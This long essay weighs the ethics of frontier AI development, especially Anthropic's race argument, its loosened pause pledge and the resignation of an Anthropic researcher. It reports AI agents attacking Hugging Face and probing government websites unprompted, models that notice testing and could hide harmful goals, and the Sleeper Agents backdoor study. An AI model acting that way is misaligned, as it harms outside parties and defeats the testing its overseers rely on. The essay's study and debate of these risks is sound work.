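One of his own comparisons is awkward for this part of the case. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, Anthropic can't justify the models it built before 2023 mainly by what they taught about alignment. It could reply that reaching the front of the field takes time, and that it needed the staff, money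 and methods in place before the important work could begin. That is reasonable, but it means that any acceleration of AI development came before most of the benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first lab to build superintelligence decides what happens to everyone. Each of the existing labs would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it got there first, while a careful newcomer would carry 15%. The newcomer has a one in four chance of leading. Without it, the risk is 30%. With it, the risk is

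(0.75 × 30%) + (0.25 × 15%) = 26.25%.

The newcomer has lowered the risk by 3.75 percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that saves an expected 300 million lives, which would be a strong reason to start the company.

But another competitor may make everyone hurry. Suppose the newcomer's arrival adds five points to every lab's risk, including its own. The total is then

(0.75 × 35%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 31.25%.

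The world is now more dangerous than if the newcomer had stayed out, even though the newcomer is still much more careful than its rivals. Its entry does good if it adds less than 3.75 points to every lab's risk, and harm if it adds more.

In general, the newcomer breaks even when the risk it adds equals its chance of leading multiplied by the difference between its rivals' risk and its own. The table keeps the rivals' risk at 30% and shows how many percentage points of risk the newcomer can add before it does more harm than good.

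| Newcomer's own risk | 10% chance of leading | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 points | 6.25 points | 12.5 points |
| 15% | 1.5 points | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 25% | 0.5 points | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |

A lab that is only slightly safer than its rivals does more good than harm only if it barely speeds them up. A lab with a better chance of leading could speed them up more and still do net good, but labs usually improve their chances by building faster, which makes the others hurry.

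Amodei would say that this leaves out the Race to the Top. Suppose the newcomer's example also lowers each rival's risk by two points, from 35% to 33%. The total is then 29.75%, slightly lower than if the newcomer had never existed. So he could accept that Anthropic adds five points by speeding up the race and still be right that it reduces the danger overall. But nobody has measured either effect, and a small error in estimating either one can reverse the answer.

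It is also hard to say what would have happened without Anthropic. Many of its researchers might be working at OpenAI or Google instead, where they would speed up those companies and perhaps make them more careful. Some of what people credit to Anthropic, or blame on it, would have happened anyway.

### When the second lab matters too

Critics reject the example's assumption that only the leading lab matters, because the other labs will still exist after one finishes first. Unless the winner can stop everyone else from building superintelligence, which would be an alarming power for a company to have, each lab's system can cause a catastrophe of its own.

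Suppose an existing lab has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe and a more careful newcomer has a 15% risk. If both build superintelligence and the risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. The newcomer has therefore raised the total risk from 30% to 40.5%. To leave the world no worse off, it would have to reduce the existing lab's risk to about 17.6% or lower.

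A warning from Amodei supports the critics here. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as warning that even if Anthropic and most other companies operate completely safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. Anthropic's caution can then protect people from a careless rival only by changing what the rival does, either by example or through the law.

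A safe model might also help defend people against unsafe ones, as Amodei hopes. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a model good at finding software flaws can find them before an attacker does. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. An engineered virus would be harder to defend against, because it could kill millions before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

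### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

Critics say that Anthropic's founders helped start the race they now want to slow. In January 2020, while still at OpenAI, Amodei co-authored *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose lead author, Jared Kaplan, also went on to co-found Anthropic. *Scaling Laws* found a regular pattern in how language models get better at predicting text as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. This gave companies good reason to expect that spending more on bigger models would pay off. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, a very large model that several of Anthropic's future founders had helped build.

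Someone would probably have found the pattern without them, since a team at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. But Baidu's paper did not start a race, and the people who did the work in 2020 also had the money and computers to act on it. They may have brought the race forward by months or years, though no one knows. Founders who say it would have happened anyway should be careful with that estimate, as Hinton should have been with his "week or two".

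Anthropic's early conduct counts in its favour, because it suggests the company cared about more than winning. It had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid accelerating the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

Since then Anthropic has competed hard for the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as winning the race. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to improve them.

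Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but says a leader can pull other companies further towards good practice. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and is drawing its rivals into both. He thinks even the best practices available are badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the field. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still run the race to better practices.

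This last point is difficult for Anthropic, which has to show both that a careful lab should exist and that the extra influence it gains by leading is worth the extra speed. Amodei has not estimated how much weaker the Race to the Top would be if Anthropic stayed a few months behind OpenAI.

### What Anthropic has done for regulation

Anthropic has a better record on government regulation. In September 2023 it published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In 2025 Amodei also publicly opposed an attempt in Washington to block state regulation of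 AI without putting any federal rules in place.

Some of the credit belongs to researchers outside the company, who had worked on the idea of such policies before Anthropic adopted one, and to the British government, which asked AI companies for theirs ahead of its 2023 safety summit. But legislators find it much easier to require something that a successful company already does, because nobody can then claim it is impossible. The drawback is that the law may require no more than the companies were willing to offer.

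According to Lawfare, Amodei answers the charge that such rules favour rich companies by saying that the Californian and New York laws exempt smaller firms, since some provisions apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Startups reply that they still face compliance costs despite the exemptions.

Amodei no longer thinks such laws are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but by the end of November Congress had still passed no law allowing this. The Democrats, who were about to take control of both houses, said they would make AI a priority. Anthropic has influenced the rules, but no law Congress has passed would stop a reckless competitor.

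### The pledge to pause

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. In it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was close to the written stopping point that Saunders recommends.

Anthropic weakened the promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for regular risk reports, some with outside reviewers. Anthropic revised the policy three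 more times by the end of May.

The company again relies on the race argument. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make the company's decisions more transparent. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop important commitments if other companies did not make similar ones, so those commitments were not guaranteed.

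This argument has some merit, since a pause that merely lets a less careful rival go ahead may save nobody. But Anthropic had the same reason to doubt a unilateral pause in 2023, when it made the promise and won considerable trust by doing so. A pledge to stop is valuable because it still applies when stopping would hurt the company. Amodei says that responsible practices attract recruits. If the pledge drew some people to work at Anthropic, the company had already received part of the benefit of making it.

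Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to it. He still gives it credit for saying so openly, since breaking the promise quietly later would have been worse. That seems right, but openness about a broken promise doesn't replace the protection the promise gave. The change also suggests that the Race to the Top can lower standards. Anthropic had hoped its example would lead others to accept binding limits, and when they didn't, it loosened its own.

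### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Seven months later, in a September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that in July a large group of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

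He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so they could check whether the lab was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law might otherwise prevent such an agreement. Lastly, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

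Anthropic's main competitors supported its call to slow down. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave the most dangerous systems running inside the companies, where the trouble in July began.

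Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but governments did not. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and was telling investors that it could one day compete for $30 trillion of business. A limit that keeps every company in its present position suits the leader best. This is a good reason to let someone else set the limit, and Amodei wants governments to have that power. But it doesn't justify dismissing the proposal, because a slowdown would do very little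 without the leader.

### What had changed by December

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had set up a line for reporting AI incidents with China. OpenAI had also shown that a lab can stop without waiting for the others. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026).

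On 19 November Anthropic completed the largest initial share offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei published a second essay and announced that the company would delay training its next model from November to January, or longer if its safety work wasn't ready. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety and security projects. It will now wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

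A delay of at least six weeks is short by most standards, but Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. So the company gave up valuable time without any promise from its rivals, which is more than one would expect from the race argument. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company.

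Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say there what evidence would persuade the company. Its old pledge to pause did include a condition that outsiders could at least try to check.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but disputes its main assumption. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he seems to think that the United States could get most of the way there alone. Lifland believes that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement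 is probably necessary. If he is right, winning the race would be unsafe even if every American company, not just one, were as careful as possible.

### How honest competitors produce a race

One weakness of the race argument is that every lab can use it. Altman used it against Google, and the founders of Anthropic could use it against OpenAI. People at each lab can easily and sincerely believe that theirs is the safest, because they see their own precautions firsthand and their rivals' mistakes in the news, but at most one group can be right.

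Suppose there are two labs and, for simplicity, only the leading lab's system affects the outcome. Each lab believes that its own system would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe and the other's 30%. A lab that slows down cuts its own system's risk by ten percentage points. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of leading, but a lab that slows down alone has only a one in ten chance. The table shows the total risk as either lab sees it.

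| | The other lab races | The other lab slows down |
|---|---|---|
| This lab races | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| This lab slows down | 27.5% | 12.5% |

If a lab expects its rival to race, it will conclude that it should race too, because slowing down alone would raise the risk from 22.5% to 27.5%. It can reach this conclusion purely out of concern for everyone's safety. Its rival reasons the same way, so both race, and each points to the other as proof that the technology is coming regardless.

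Now suppose that both labs are wrong about how careful they are, and that each really carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it races and 20% if it slows down. Racing then leaves the world with a 30% risk instead of 20%. Neither lab intends this, and each would honestly tell its employees that it is making the world safer.

The table also shows that a lab would want to slow down if it could be sure that its rival would do the same, because 12.5% is better than 15.5%. In this example, both labs would slow down if they had reason to trust each other, even if nobody's values changed.

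Money makes it harder for both labs to slow down. A lab that races while its rival slows down might win most of the market, and it estimates that racing adds only three percentage points to the risk. A company that wants the profits badly enough will promise to slow down and then cheat. Even a company that wouldn't cheat has to worry that its rival might.

### Promising to stop if others stop

A conditional promise is meant to solve this problem. A lab that promises to stop if its rivals stop never has to fall behind by stopping alone, so it can't object that the promise would let someone less careful take the lead. But the promise changes nothing until the others join, because until then the lab can carry on as before.

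In June 2026 Anthropic said it would favour a pause if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). That is a better position than refusing ever to pause, but it leaves open which labs would have to stop and how anyone would check that they had. If every company sets equally vague conditions, each can wait indefinitely for the others.

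A more useful promise would take effect automatically. Suppose five labs each sign a statement that they will stop on a certain date if the other four have signed. No lab has to stop first, and all five are committed once the last one signs. However, any one lab can prevent the pause by refusing to sign. A promise that needed only the two leading companies would be much easier to arrange, but the others would use the time to catch up. Amodei estimates that the Americans are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so an agreement between American labs could allow a pause of months, but not the many years that Lifland wants.

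Anthropic's June position is to carry on until the others agree to stop, whereas Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan risks part of the lead, but it gives China a reason to believe the promise.

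Labs that want to stop at the same point also need a way to measure how far they have got. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each lab would adopt the same limits and promise not to pass one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November and offered a starting point for shared safety standards.

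Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own figures. He welcomed shared measures but thought loss had several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models hardly improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though they became far more capable. He adds that companies prepare their text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A lab could therefore keep to a limit based on loss and still build a much more dangerous model.

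These are practical problems, and two fierce competitors had at least begun to show each other figures they would normally keep secret, though they had not yet agreed on a limit. Competition law may also stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved. Embedded evaluators could help with trust, since they would see whether a company had really stopped, and a law could punish one that hadn't.

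A conditional promise would also make the race argument easier to judge. If a company builds dangerous models only because its rivals will, as it claims, it has no good reason to refuse to promise to stop when they do, provided it can verify that they have stopped. If it refuses anyway, the public and its employees can reasonably conclude that it is racing for some other reason. A company that makes the promise while its rivals refuse has a stronger excuse for continuing than it had before.

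## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

An AI company may want to wait until its rivals slow down before it does, but an employee can quit on his own. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company.

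### What Coxon said

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. This is capabilities work, meaning that it aims to make models more powerful. He began at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He left after four months. Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, so he left with none, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. If he had stayed until November, he would have owned some shortly before the company's record share offering.

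Coxon explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was marketing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

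Coxon then asked why such people go on building. He thought many OpenAI staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called this an arrogant gamble that no one should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff chat software. He argued that people should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available before trying to solve alignment in a hurry.

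This objection is more useful than repeating that the risk is high, which many people at the labs already accept. They defend their work by saying the technology is coming regardless, and Coxon answered that they have no right to be so sure. He was fairly hopeful about the alternatives. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Fortune (2026) complained that warnings like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is true of many such warnings, but a little unfair to Coxon, who had made a proposal.

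His criticism of Anthropic was also narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it would have to cut corners if the pressure continued, and thought its staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

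Coxon ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took this as a call for others to follow his lead. But Coxon did not ask anyone to resign, and a researcher could do what he asked by organising her colleagues while keeping her job.

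### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger responded within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Speaking for himself, he said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

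Hubinger's 10% is one man's judgement, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. But his estimate isn't unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of AI.

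Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan matters more than the number. It makes his work more urgent, because someone has to find a plan, but it also makes it harder to defend the company for building more powerful models in the meantime. So it is quite possible that he should stay at Anthropic and that the company should stop building those models.

### What leaving achieves

By resigning, Coxon stopped contributing to the race. The Next Web reports that he was leaving the industry altogether, whereas a researcher who moves to a rival speeds up the rival instead. The effect was probably small. Few people have three years' experience of pretraining at the two leading labs, but Anthropic could hire others who do, and Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race on its own.

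Coxon could have asked to move to safety work inside Anthropic. In November he told the news agency AFP that he would ideally like to do safety research, but thought there was not enough time and that only political action would slow the companies down (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026). Since his posts reached more than 100 million people, he may well have done more good by leaving than by becoming one more safety researcher. But he was "very surprised" by the reaction, and most people who quit a job over AI get far less attention. When he resigned, he could expect only a small chance that many people would listen, so the main reason to go was to stop doing work he thought was wrong.

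Earlier resignations had different results. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, so he kept working for an AI developer, but one he trusted more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He later published widely read forecasts of AI development.

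Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned early in 2026. In his farewell letter, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that the world was in peril from a series of crises, of which AI was only one. Because the letter is so general, a company would find it hard to answer, but a regulator would find nothing in it to investigate.

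Someone who has left can also be a more believable witness. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could give his reasons openly, unlike Rotblat, whom the army had silenced. But according to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he had no secrets to reveal. His testimony was valuable mainly as evidence that the fear inside the labs is sincere. Hubinger's reply is at least as good evidence of that, since he still had a job to lose and his employer was weeks away from a share offering. Hubinger will also see the next model before the public does, while Coxon's knowledge is already going out of date.

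### Carlsmith's defence of joining

Ten months before Coxon resigned, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the fullest defence that someone who fears the technology has given for working at Anthropic. It explains why he was giving up a job at a grant-making foundation to help design the character of the company's Claude models.

Carlsmith concedes nearly everything Coxon would later say. He thinks the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no developer has an adequate plan. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence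 is that somebody else may build it anyway.

He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can do some useful things better than others can, such as testing the most capable models and publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. A world without Anthropic seems worse to him, though he admits that he would also have to consider what its staff would be doing instead. He is wary of counting on good actions that would cripple the company's business. That caution is sensible, but it weakens his case, because one of the most valuable things Anthropic could do is drop out of the race at the right moment, which would be ruinously expensive.

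Carlsmith also argues that he could be right to work at the company even if it did more harm than good. He accepts that a new employee usually strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. For example, a doctor in a cruel prison that should not exist may still do a great deal of good for the prisoners.

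The doctor may also make the prison look more humane than it is. Carlsmith similarly worries that people might take his joining Anthropic as an endorsement, so he lists his disagreements with the company. He expects to be more worried than most of its staff about AI escaping human control, and thinks he might push harder for regulation. He also arranged to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and says he would see losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

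He is less convincing on whether such work is morally permissible as well as useful. He doesn't try to settle the question, relying instead on a strong intuition that some people he knows, such as Hubinger, are right to work on safety at AI companies. An intuition about people one likes and is about to join is weak evidence. He would do better to argue, as some defenders of aid workers in refugee camps do, that enough good can outweigh complicity, and then show that his work will do that much good.

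One reader commented that the essay reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of campaigning for an international treaty. This isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith says that a pause would buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that people inside the labs can also help bring about a slowdown. But he declines to explain how he compared the job with other work he could have done. That comparison may matter more than any of the arguments he does give, because many people could fill a post at Anthropic and few philosophers have written as much about these risks from outside the industry.

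Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps at some point drop out of the race even if nobody else does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Readers asked him how one could tell when that point had come. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one of them quoted an answer from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Karnofsky would not want to take part if an AI could cause unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would persuade others to stop or just make them laugh.

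This promise is more specific than most, but keeping it depends on seeing the signs. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when developers are testing them and reason about it. A model with harmful goals might therefore behave well until it was too late, and an employee who plans to leave once the signs are clear may never see them.

### Shares and gifts

Coxon was not fully independent of OpenAI, because he still owned shares in it. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" and said he had kept them because "I like money, bro". After people ridiculed him, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Owning them doesn't make his warning less believable, since the slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value. But until he made that promise, he stood to profit from work he condemned.

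Readers had raised the same problem with Carlsmith. One thought a person who assesses whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company, and someone else answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to take the shares for the time being, so that he could do good by giving money away and because they would give him and his family security and freedom.

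Promising to give the money away reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. According to a comment in the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their shares. Someone who donates shares worth $2 million therefore directs $8 million to charity, and the total rises with the share price. A generous employee may want the company to succeed even more than a selfish one does, because a charity that saves lives can always use another million dollars, while a rich person has little use for it.

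Refusing the shares would avoid a financial conflict of interest, but one commenter suggested that staff may listen more readily to a colleague who can say that slowing down would cost her money too. The public cannot check such a claim, and would probably trust her more if she owned no shares.

### Is safety work exempt?

Coxon trained more powerful models and Hubinger studies how to make models safe, so Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay. The case for staying depends on making the outcome less dangerous, and a pretraining researcher like Coxon has few chances to do that. Some critics claim that technical safety research does more harm than good, which would weaken Hubinger's case for staying.

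They can point to the method that made chatbots popular. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Several researchers who worried about alignment, including Leike, Amodei and Paul Christiano, developed it in a 2017 paper, partly to get machines to pursue goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT, whose success set off a commercial race.

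Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that other people would soon have found a similar way to make models useful. Without RLHF, he thought, the public would have underestimated the technology for longer, and progress would have been more sudden when someone did make it useful. This is plausible, but it is the replaceability argument again, which is no more reliable when safety researchers use it. Carlsmith thinks some people have been too fastidious about whether safety work speeds up AI, but accepts that there are good arguments on both sides.

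The critics are right about some safety research, but that doesn't mean all of it is harmful. A researcher can ask whether her company would release a more powerful system if her project succeeded. If so, she needs to show that her project would reduce the system's danger by more than the extra power would increase it.

Some of Hubinger's own research does well on this test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. No customer would pay for such a model, and the result gave companies a reason to trust their safety training less. Carlsmith's work on Claude's character is harder to classify, because a model with good judgement may be less likely to do something terrible but is also a better product.

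A safety researcher can help her company in other ways, whatever she studies. Her presence may reassure customers and regulators and attract talented people who go on to do capabilities work. She can reduce this effect by saying publicly how bad she thinks the situation is, as Hubinger did, though a company may still benefit from employing someone so frank.

### The higher fall

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a more radical argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They assume that AI systems will eventually fail whatever we do, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures allow systems to become more powerful before they fail. On these assumptions, safety measures make the eventual disaster worse, just as a climber whose rope is bound to snap will be hurt more the higher it lets him climb.

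This argument is strong if we accept its assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without safety work, an AI system fails early and kills 10,000 people, and everyone then stops building such systems. With safety work, nothing goes wrong until AI is powerful enough for a failure to kill all eight billion people. Safety work would then reduce expected deaths only if it brought the chance of that failure below one in 800,000, which no safety researcher claims to be close to achieving.

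The obvious reply is that failure isn't inevitable, and another is that safety measures could limit the damage when a system fails. Cappelen and his co-authors consider both and think that neither clearly succeeds. They have a point, because a superintelligent system would have to remain safe for as long as it existed, and researchers can rarely guarantee that about anything. But if failure is certain and gets worse with power, the natural conclusion is that we should stop building more powerful systems. Continuing to build them without safeguards, in the hope of an early disaster, would be a horrible way to reach the same result.

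The example also assumes that an early failure would make everyone stop. The Hugging Face attack in July was an early failure, yet according to Nolan, on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. An accident that killed 10,000 people would get a much stronger response, though perhaps not a permanent one. If companies resume building after each disaster, leaving out safety measures allows the small disasters without preventing the large one.

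Still, the argument is a good reason to prefer some kinds of safety work to others. A technique that prevents small, visible failures but not large ones could hide a problem until it is deadly. Research that shows why a model is dangerous, or helps outsiders check whether a company has stopped, doesn't have that drawback, because such research makes it easier to stop before systems become too powerful.

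### Asking for a slowdown from inside

In July 2026, two months before Coxon left, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs spoke up without resigning. They signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. According to Insider.gr, they wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that companies were under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

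Signing the letter was fairly safe once chief executives and chief scientists had signed. Its request was also weaker than its title suggests, since someone can want the option of slowing down without ever wanting to use it. But the letter let people who would not resign put their names to a shared concern, and it showed that leaders of rival companies had the same concern.

The signatories also had a power that Coxon lacked. A company with many good applicants can easily replace one researcher, but it could not have quickly replaced several hundred experienced specialists who jointly refused to work on AI that improves itself. They could have made their refusal conditional on staff at other labs joining, which would have answered the objection that a careful company would fall behind. Coxon asked for something close to this when he urged researchers to call for different conditions, though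 it would have been much riskier for the signatories than a letter.

### "Stop racing"

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that all these people were missing the obvious answer, which was that a company that believes it is building a weapon of mass destruction should simply stop. He described Hubinger and Marks as saying that their company was building what they believed to be such a weapon, and that they had no interest in stopping.

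Newport was objecting to *agents*, not to all work on AI. Agents are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. He thinks most of them are harmless, including the ones programmers use every day. The ones he considers dangerous have hacking tools and few safety checks, and run for days without supervision. He believes that Anthropic and OpenAI could give these up with almost no effect on their expected revenue, because customers don't need them. He doubts that such agents could ever become superintelligent, but thinks they can do enormous harm anyway.

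His proposal has the great advantage that people who disagree about extinction can all support it. A company that gave up one dangerous kind of agent would still have its products, income and safety researchers, so it couldn't claim that its only alternative was to close. It would also be hard to argue that a company needs to run a hacking agent unsupervised for days to compete in selling office software.

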